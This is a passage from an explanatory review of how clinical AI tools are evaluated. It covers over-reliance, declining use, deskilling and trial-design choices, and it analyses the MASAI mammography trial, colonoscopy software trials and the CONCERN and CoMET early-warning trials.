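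Over-reliance can do much less damage when a tool makes its own mistakes and makes few of them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, the wrong answer led the pathologist into error. These 12 cases are 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the AI's mistakes. The 0.2% would matter most to a hospital considering this tool, but the 10% is more useful for judging a less accurate one.

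### Falling use

Clinicians who never open a tool get no benefit from it. Case-based trials tend to miss this kind of under-reliance, because participants have signed up to spend an hour or so with the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that followed SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. The study included 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the tool.

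Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who used the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 17% six hours later. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations. The average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, which is unsurprising given that doctors in one of them were using the tool less and less.

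Yesil blames the decline on fatigue. That could explain the fall within a shift, although the patients or the workload may also differ late in the day. It doesn't explain the fall over four weeks, since doctors start each shift fresh. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which patients the tool was worth opening for and sensibly used it less.

Use of a tool doesn't always fall over time. In the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, staff used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months, and use rose at nearly every clinic. By the last month, use was above 60% at seven of the 16 clinics. A four-week trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate later use, depending on the clinic.

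### Loss of skill

Clinicians who work with AI for months may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

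Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, either before or after their centres introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

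This was an observational before-and-after comparison, a limitation that Budzyń and colleagues stress, according to a press release carried by Scimex. Also, once a centre has AI, the examinations done without it may no longer be typical. If doctors reserved AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill.

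A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
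| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced endoscopists while they had the AI was statistically significant. This trial had no randomised control group either, and the less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have masked a loss. For the experienced group, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is still possible.

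Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully on days without the AI, then return to searching carefully once it is permanently removed. If so, the loss matters most in hospitals where AI is available for only some patients. It could also distort trials in which the same doctors treat patients with and without the tool. If those doctors do worse without it than they did before they started using it, the comparison will exaggerate the tool's benefit.

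### What the clinician's final say is worth

The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not displace it, according to epocrates, and in policy arguments people often cite the clinician's final say as a reason to consider a tool safe. It does stop some errors, but how many depends on the tool and the workplace. The share of cases in which a tool's mistake gets through is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its mistakes that clinicians accept. In the lung pathology trial, this was 2.3% times 10%, or about 0.2% of readings. In the Kenyan review, it was 7.8% times 58%, or about 4.6% of visits. A clinician had the final say in both studies, but they defined mistakes differently, so the comparison is rough.

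Clinicians also use their final say to reject good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 responses, so physicians would have scored 87.5% instead of 82.6% if they had copied every answer. By using their own judgement, they avoided 31 of CORA's errors but made 67 that CORA had not. On those numbers, giving physicians the final say did more good than harm only if the errors it prevented were on average more than twice as serious as the ones it introduced.

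Multiple-choice questions can't show whether they were. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, which made up less than half of the original pool. CORA may well be wrong more often on the rest, which would give physicians more errors to catch.

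## Choosing whom to randomise and what to measure

Only a live trial can show whether patients fare better or worse because of the mistakes that clinicians catch, miss or introduce. Researchers designing one must choose whom to randomise, who may know which group a patient is in, what to count as success, how many patients to recruit and whether the software may change during the trial.

### Patients, clinicians, wards or hospitals

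Randomising individual patients is the simplest design and usually needs the fewest patients. It suits software that reads medical images, because the software can mark one scan and skip the next, and a radiologist learns little about one patient's scan from the marks on another's.

Written advice is different because clinicians can learn from it. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, checks a clinical officer's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* describes how it prompted an officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri will probably listen to the next infant with a fast pulse whether or not the tool prompts her. If the researchers had randomised patients, that infant could have been in the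 control group. The tool would then have improved care in both groups, an effect called contamination, which makes a real benefit look smaller than it is.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* therefore randomised the officers. Across 16 clinics, 52 officers worked with the tool and 51 without it. This is cluster randomisation, with each officer's patients forming one cluster. It reduced contamination but didn't remove it, because officers in the same building could still discuss cases. The analysis excluded 306 patients, 2.9% of those recruited, who saw officers from both groups because of shift changes, follow-up reviews or their own preferences. A configuration fault also temporarily gave some control officers the tool, affecting 45 visits.

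Randomising 103 officers is less likely to produce comparable groups than randomising 9,000 patients. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If one clinic has sicker patients than another, the raw totals can mislead, so the analysis has to adjust for the clinic. Staff may also know each clinician's group before patients arrive, and could send a worrying case to someone who has the tool.

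Randomising whole wards, clinics or hospitals keeps close colleagues in the same group. Contamination then comes mainly from staff who rotate between wards and patients who transfer, and is rarest between hospitals. But hospitals also differ most from one another, and a trial can seldom recruit many. With only one unit in each group, as in the emergency department study of SHAKED, nobody can separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the two units.

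In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and switches it on at a randomly chosen date, until all the wards have it. This suits a hospital that means to introduce the tool everywhere anyway. Staff who move from an early ward to a late one can still carry habits with them, but the bigger problem is time. Wards mostly have the tool in the later months, when other things may have improved too. Here are invented figures for four wards of equal size and a tool that does nothing:

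| Month | Death rate on every ward | Wards with the tool | Wards without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 9% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6% | 4 | 0 |

Pooling the months gives a death rate of 7% with the tool and 9% without it, although the tool prevented no deaths. Comparing wards within the same month removes this error.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared two care plans for each patient instead of two groups of patients. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics assessed the plans without knowing which were written after the feedback. Because both plans are for the same patient, differences between patients can't affect the comparison. Contamination is still possible, because workers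 may write better first drafts as they learn from the feedback, or less careful ones because they expect a correction. Each patient can receive only one course of treatment, so the design can't show which plan would have led to better health.

### Who can be blinded

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which group a patient is in. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can blind both doctor and patient, but clinicians know whether they have an AI tool. A dummy tool would have to give plausible but useless advice about real patients, which no ethics committee should accept. Clinicians who know they are in the control group may try harder to show that they don't need the tool, or refer more patients because they feel less sure without it.

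If only clinicians see the tool, it is fairly easy to blind everyone else. In the Kenyan trial, patients learned at consent that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but not whether their own clinician had it. The interviewers who phoned them 3 and 14 days later didn't know either. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each possible treatment failure from a summary that omitted the patient's trial group, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve. Blinding matters most for outcomes that, unlike death, need judgement. An interviewer who expects the tool to work, for example, may be quicker to record a lingering cough as resolved.

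Reviewers who grade clinicians' notes are harder to blind. AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer who recognised a language model's style could guess which group a note came from.

Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026), in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, reviewed 84 trials of AI tools that patients used. They classed 64.3% as open-label, meaning everybody knew who had the tool, and 6.0% as double-blind. They recommend double blinding wherever feasible, but it usually isn't feasible with a clinician in the loop. A more realistic standard is to blind patients and everyone who measures the outcome.

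### What to count as success

Researchers normally name one primary outcome in advance and use it to calculate how large the trial must be. If they measured ten unrelated outcomes of a useless tool, there would be a 40% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level, so choosing the outcome afterwards could easily make the tool appear to work. The health non-profit PATH sponsored the Kenyan trial, and its protocol, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), is dated March 2025, the month before the first patient enrolled.

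| Type of outcome | Example | What a gain would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cancers found | Clinicians judge more cases correctly | Whether treatment changes |
| Process measure | Share of patients who get the right antibiotic | Clinicians act differently | Whether patients do better |
| Workload | Minutes spent on each note | The tool saves time | Whether care suffers |
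| Patient outcome | Deaths within 30 days | Patients do better | Which step produced the gain |

Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials and found that 54% had a primary outcome related to diagnostic performance, according to a summary by Zah and colleagues. Another 21% measured how clinicians managed care, 17% measured patients' behaviour and symptoms, and 8% measured clinical decisions.

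Process measures tend to change sooner and in more patients than health does, which makes them appealing, but a language model can improve the record of care without improving the care. For example, an officer might copy a suggested treatment plan into the notes and then prescribe what she would have prescribed anyway. A grader would rate the plan higher even though the patient's treatment was the same. It can also be unclear whether a change in a process measure is an improvement. Kenyan officers with AI Consult classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. They may have overlooked some of the risk, or, as the researchers suggest, the tool may have identified that some of these patients already had diabetes.

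Patient outcomes avoid these problems but are often rare. Researchers can get more events by combining several into a composite outcome. The Kenyan trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, made an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or had a safety event, which included a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Such a composite makes the trial more sensitive, but it counts a return visit for a cough as much as a death. It also includes some process errors, so fewer failures wouldn't necessarily mean healthier patients. Two weeks is also too short to show most of the benefit of finding diabetes or high blood pressure, because that benefit appears over years.

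### Better, or no worse

A superiority trial tests whether the tool improves the outcome, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether any worsening is smaller than a margin set in advance. Non-inferiority is the right test when the tool is mainly meant to improve something other than that outcome, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where AI was meant to save radiologists' time without increasing the number of missed cancers.

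Suppose that 4% of ordinary notes leave out something serious, and a hospital would accept up to one percentage point more from a scribe that saves its doctors time. A trial with 4,800 notes in each group finds serious omissions in 4.0% of notes without the scribe and 4.3% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 1.1 points. Because 1.1 exceeds the one-point margin, the trial hasn't shown non-inferiority. With 12,000 notes in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and the scribe passes, even though slightly more of its notes had serious omissions. With a two-point margin, it would have passed in the smaller trial too, so whoever sets the margin strongly influences the result.

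Contamination and low use are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, where they can hide real harm, than in a superiority trial, where they count against the tool by hiding a real benefit. If clinicians hardly ever open a bad tool, the two groups will have similar results and the tool will meet the criterion for non-inferiority.

A superiority trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown non-inferiority either. The Kenyan researchers make this point about safety, since they had set no non-inferiority margin beforehand and the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Their estimate for treatment failures ranged from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. That would have met a margin of five per 1,000, but anyone who already knows the result can choose a margin that it meets.

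### How many patients a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if the tool works as well as the researchers assumed. For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, a standard formula gives the number of patients in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates without and with the tool, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number of patients.

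Randomising clinicians raises the number further. An officer who tends to miss pneumonia will miss it in many patients, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. The design effect is the factor by which the trial has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho), the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between clinicians. It is 0 if one clinician's patients are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same outcome. The Kenyan researchers planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that a ρ of only about 0.006 (0.5 ÷ 89) is enough to make the trial 50% larger.

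They expected 2% of control patients to have a treatment failure and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. The table works through their assumptions, then repeats the calculation for a fall to 1.6%:

| Step | Fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | Fall from 2.0% to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group, from the formula | 2,300 | 17,300 |
| Both groups together | 4,600 | 35,000 |
| Multiplied by the design effect of 1.5 | 6,900 | 52,000 |
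| Divided by 0.9, to allow for losing 10% of patients | 7,700 | 58,000 |

The researchers aimed for 9,000 patients, somewhat more cautious than the formula's 7,700. But halving the failures was an optimistic target. Even if perfect decisions could prevent half of all failures, failures would fall by only 27% if 53% of cases got through all six links from output to patient, as in the earlier example.

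Detecting a fall to 1.6% would take about 640 officers with 90 patients each. Asking 100 officers to see more patients would not have been enough, because the design effect grows with m. However many patients each officer sees, the effective sample size (the number of unrelated patients who would provide the same information) can't exceed the number of officers divided by ρ. For 100 officers, this limit is about 18,000, roughly half of the 35,000 needed. If the researchers had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with the same ρ, the limit would have been about 2,800, too few patients to detect even a halving.

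Randomising patients would avoid the design effect but bring back contamination. If the control group picked up 30% of the tool's benefit, the measured difference would be 70% of the true one, and the trial would need 1 ÷ 0.7², or about twice as many patients. A design effect of 1.5 would require only 1.5 times as many. With that design effect, randomising clinicians requires fewer patients if contamination would hide more than about 18% of the benefit. It also gives a more accurate estimate, because recruiting more patients makes a contaminated result more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

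The choice of outcome affects the number of patients needed even more. Before allowing for clustering or lost patients, a trial needs about 770 patients to detect a rise in good treatment plans from 50% to 60%. It needs about 2,900 to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%, which might be realistic in intensive care, and 35,000 to detect the same relative fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

Serious events in primary care are rarer still. During the Kenyan trial, PATH asked two independent academics how much larger it would have to be to test whether the tool reduced serious adverse events, meaning deaths and hospital admissions. They estimated from simulations that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Serious adverse events affected 17 of 4,654 control patients. By the standard formula, detecting a 25% reduction from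 that rate would take about 120,000 patients, before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000, according to WEMU.

### Whether the model may change

A trial's result applies to the version of the tool that clinicians used. In the Kenyan trial, this was AI Consult 2.0 running on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, with fixed instructions and settings. The version also includes the supporting software and hardware, which Vasey and colleagues define as part of an AI system along with the algorithm. The supporting software matters. The Toronto kidney model, for example, failed when images arrived as PNG files.

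Keeping the whole system unchanged during the trial makes the result easier to interpret. If a supplier updates the model halfway through, the trial measures the average effect of two tools, one of which may no longer be available. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet may not be able to prevent such updates.

According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, contributors to Vasey and colleagues' guideline had mixed opinions about deliberately changing a system during an early live evaluation, because a change can make the results harder to interpret. Fixing an obvious fault seems worth that drawback in a small early study, but it usually isn't in a large trial meant to settle whether a tool works, unless the fault is dangerous.

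Fosset and colleagues propose rules for updating predictive tools during a trial. Researchers would list the permitted changes in advance, such as recalibrating risk scores, and rule out others, such as a new model architecture. In their example, a sepsis model's risk scores become inaccurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for that age group, recalibrates the model, tests it in silent running for seven days and turns the alerts back on. Fosset and colleagues also suggest borrowing from adaptive platform trials, which can add new versions as extra groups and drop old ones.

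For this to work, randomisation has to continue throughout, so that each version has control patients from the same months. Each version is also tested on fewer patients. If the Kenyan researchers had divided their 9,000 patients equally among three successive versions, each would have had 3,000, far fewer than the 7,700 needed to detect even a halving of failures.

### What trialists should report

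Readers can judge these choices only if trialists describe them. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the general checklist for trial protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for reports of finished trials. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues) covers small early live studies. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and puts more weight on safety and on human factors, such as how easy the tool is to use.

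SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI have similar requirements. Trialists should state who is meant to use the tool and for what, which version they tested, what data went in, what came out and how the output contributed to decisions. CONSORT-AI also asks whether earlier studies used the same version and whether it changed during the trial. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the evidence is about the product it is being offered. Neither checklist covers systems that keep learning from new patients, because no real examples had been found in healthcare when the checklists were written.

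User training matters because a trial's result may not hold for people who haven't had it. Doctors at a hospital that introduces a tool with a single email may not do as well as the specially trained doctors in the Pakistani trial of planted errors. Liu and colleagues add that if the instructions to users are unclear, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the tool or from misuse.

Trialists should also report any analysis of the tool's errors, or explain why they didn't do one. A tool can improve the average result while repeatedly missing one disease or failing one group of patients, and every hospital that installs it gets the same fault. Trialists should also explain how they handled poor or missing data. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of software that reads knee X-rays. If researchers excluded blurred images,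 readers need to know, because the tool may work only in ideal conditions.

Many trialists leave these details out. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a 2024 review of 65 trials, found that the median report met 90% of the CONSORT-AI guideline, but that the algorithm version was among the items that reports often omitted. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found much wider gaps in 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of them about language models:

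| What trialists should report | Reports that did so fully |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | 23.0% |
| How people handled the input, and the expertise they needed | 33.8% |
| Analysis of errors | 36.5% |
| Handling of poor or missing input | 0% |

Ko and colleagues counted an item as fully reported only if the report answered every question they had derived from that item. A report that named the model but didn't mention whether it had changed during the trial would not count, so the 23% understates how many named the model.

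Part of the problem is that CONSORT-AI predates current language models. Its items on input suit scans that researchers can check for quality beforehand, but not questions that someone types during the trial. It also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and only 20 of the 74 reports included the prompt.

Good reporting also doesn't guarantee good design. Cruz Rivera and colleagues say that their guidance doesn't prescribe methods. In *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025) found 46 tools for assessing clinical studies of AI, of which 26 were reporting guides and only two dealt with the risk of bias. A trial with one ward in each group and assessors who knew which group each ward was in could satisfy every item of CONSORT-AI, as long as its report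 disclosed both facts.

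## Live trials of image-reading and early-warning tools

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed patients for longer than most trials of image-reading tools do. The researchers randomised individual women, had at least one radiologist read every scan, and waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Mammography

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast cancer screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although breast radiologists are in short supply. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance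 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

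| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. For interval cancers, the researchers tested for non-inferiority, with a margin of 20%.

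The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's 20% margin required the whole interval to lie below 1.20, which it narrowly did. With a 15% margin, the trial would have failed. At the upper end of the interval, AI would cause about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a risk of that size in return for the saving.

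MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval for the effect runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The "12% reduction" in many reports is the difference between 93 cancers without AI and 82 with it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 41% of the time. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

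Much of the coverage did not mention that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was statistically nonsignificant. ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, put the figure in the headline of its release, *MASAI RCT* (2026). A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, which is wrong. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, did label the reduction nonsignificant.

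The same caution applies to the claim of 27% fewer aggressive cancers, which is based on 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes versus 59. Gommers and colleagues present this difference as descriptive. By a rough calculation, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 11% of the time if there were no real difference, and this is one of several such comparisons.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but roughly 70% of it would remain even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. With those 77 extra cancers, the AI group's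 sensitivity would have been 78.5% even if it had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did.

The biggest open question about the trial is how those 77 cancers would have developed if they had not been found. If all of them would have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had about 77 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, so most of the 77 must have been growing too slowly to appear in that time. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that women do not need. About 23 of the 77 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and about half of these were high-grade.

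The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Counting the cancers found at the next round of screening would help, because if AI is finding dangerous cancers early, the control group should then have more of them than the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three published analyses of MASAI measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

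The trial also can't separate the effects of the software's two functions, because every woman in the AI group got both. Sorting scans by risk saved the reading time, but the marks on the images may explain why radiologists found more cancers. A hospital that used only the sorting could save as much time but find fewer cancers.

MASAI tested one product, in one country, with one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience, as the radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes. It also tested only one version of the product, Transpara 1.7. In a retrospective comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost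 the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version would therefore send more of the cancers detectable at screening to two radiologists, which is encouraging, but no radiologist in the comparison acted on the new scores.

### Colonoscopy

The gap between what doctors find and what happens to patients is even wider in colonoscopy trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with polyp-marking software and 40.4% without it (relative risk 1.30, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.45). In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

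Most of the gain was in small adenomas. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Adenomas this small usually take many years to become cancer, if they ever do. Removing more of them probably prevents some cancers, but it takes time, carries a small risk of bleeding, and can lead to more frequent examinations.

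Neither trial measured cancers or deaths, which would have required a far larger and longer study. Suppose five in every 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, and the software prevents a tenth of those cancers. A trial would need to follow about 600,000 people for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then the software would have been replaced.

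The case for these tools therefore rests on older evidence that doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop cancer. But a doctor who finds more adenomas unaided may also be more careful in other ways, such as cleaning the bowel wall and looking behind its folds. The extra adenomas found by software may not bring the same protection. (The possible loss of skill when doctors go back to working without the software is a separate cost.)

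### Two early-warning trials with different results

Early-warning scores, unlike image-reading tools, are used for ward patients whose condition can worsen within hours. Two American randomised trials of these scores, CONCERN and CoMET, had very different results.

CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check their vital signs every two hours when the ward's rule is every six, or withhold a scheduled heart drug because the pulse is unusually slow (Rossetti, 2025, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). The model turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red rating, which lets the whole team see that the nurse is worried.

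CoMET estimates how far a patient's risk of a crisis has risen, mainly using data from the heart monitor. It combines heart rhythm and breathing with laboratory results and vital signs. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's design, and *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports the result.

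| | CONCERN | CoMET |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 74 units in four hospitals | One 85-bed floor for heart patients |
| What staff saw | A coloured icon in the patient list, updated hourly | A score on monitors, updated every 15 minutes, also charted and discussed on rounds |
| What the researchers asked of staff | Nothing beyond the hospital's existing rules | To assess the patient if the score rose by 2 or more within three hours, and consider telling a doctor |
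| What they randomised | Units, for a year | Groups of about four rooms, reassigned every two months |
| Primary outcome | Deaths in hospital, and length of stay | Hours free of deterioration in the first 21 days |
| Size | 60,893 hospital encounters | 10,422 visits |
| Result | 35.6% lower risk of death | No improvement |

The figure for CONCERN comes from a hazard ratio of 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), which compares the rates at which patients died during their stay. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports 181 deaths in 33,024 encounters with the icon and 265 in 27,869 without it. NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

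Patients in the CONCERN group also had shorter stays. Rossetti and colleagues report a reduction of 11.2%, but the averages they give, 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 without, differ by only 8.6%. Sepsis was slightly less common in the CONCERN group (hazard ratio 0.925), and cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common (hazard ratio 1.249, 95% confidence interval 1.093 to 1.426), which is the clearest sign that staff acted on the icon.

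#### Why the results might differ

The two designs don't support the idea that CoMET's result came from staff being able to ignore a passive display. CONCERN's icon was at least as passive, because it did not interrupt anyone and came with no new rules about when to call a doctor. In the CoMET trial, research coordinators routinely joined ward rounds to bring up the scores and answer questions, and nurses had a guideline for responding to a rising score. Neither trial required any particular treatment.

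Other trials don't settle whether messages work better than on-screen displays such as icons. Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite a trial of more than 3,000 very premature babies in which deaths fell by 20% when staff could see a display of a risk score based on heart rate. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in which the tool sent warning messages directly to physicians. Deaths within 90 days were lower with the warnings (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomising staff to get the same score in one form or the other.

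Contamination between groups may better explain the difference between the CoMET and CONCERN results. On the CoMET floor, a nurse could look after some patients with a score on display and others without one, and the rooms switched groups every two months. CONCERN randomised whole units, so its staff had fewer chances to carry habits from one group to the other. CoMET's effect could therefore look smaller than CONCERN's even if the tools were equally good, though nobody can tell from the published design how much smaller.

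The difference in how the trials defined their outcomes matters even more. In the CoMET trial, an emergency transfer to intensive care counted as deterioration, so a tool that got patients there sooner would have scored badly on that part of the outcome. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the extra transfers in their trial as early rescue. If they had added the transfers to the deaths, the total would have been 2.1% of encounters with CONCERN and 2.3% without it, a relative gap of about 10% instead of 36%. The different definitions may therefore explain part of the contrast between the trials' results.

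CoMET's trial was also smaller. Detecting a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55% takes about 14,600 patients by the standard formula, before allowing for clustering. CoMET's outcome also included events more common than death, but the result does not rule out an effect on deaths as large as the one reported for CONCERN.

It is also plausible that nurses' worries are a better signal than heart-monitor data, or that patients on a specialised heart floor, many of whom are already on monitors, have less to gain from another warning. But the trials differ in the tool, the patients, the hospital, the outcome and the method of randomisation, so they can't show which difference was responsible.

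#### How far to trust the CONCERN result

A 35.6% fall in deaths is a large effect for a coloured icon. In the earlier example of the chain from output to patient, 53% of cases got through all six links. At that rate, the icon could prevent 35.6% of these deaths only if ideal care could prevent two-thirds of them.

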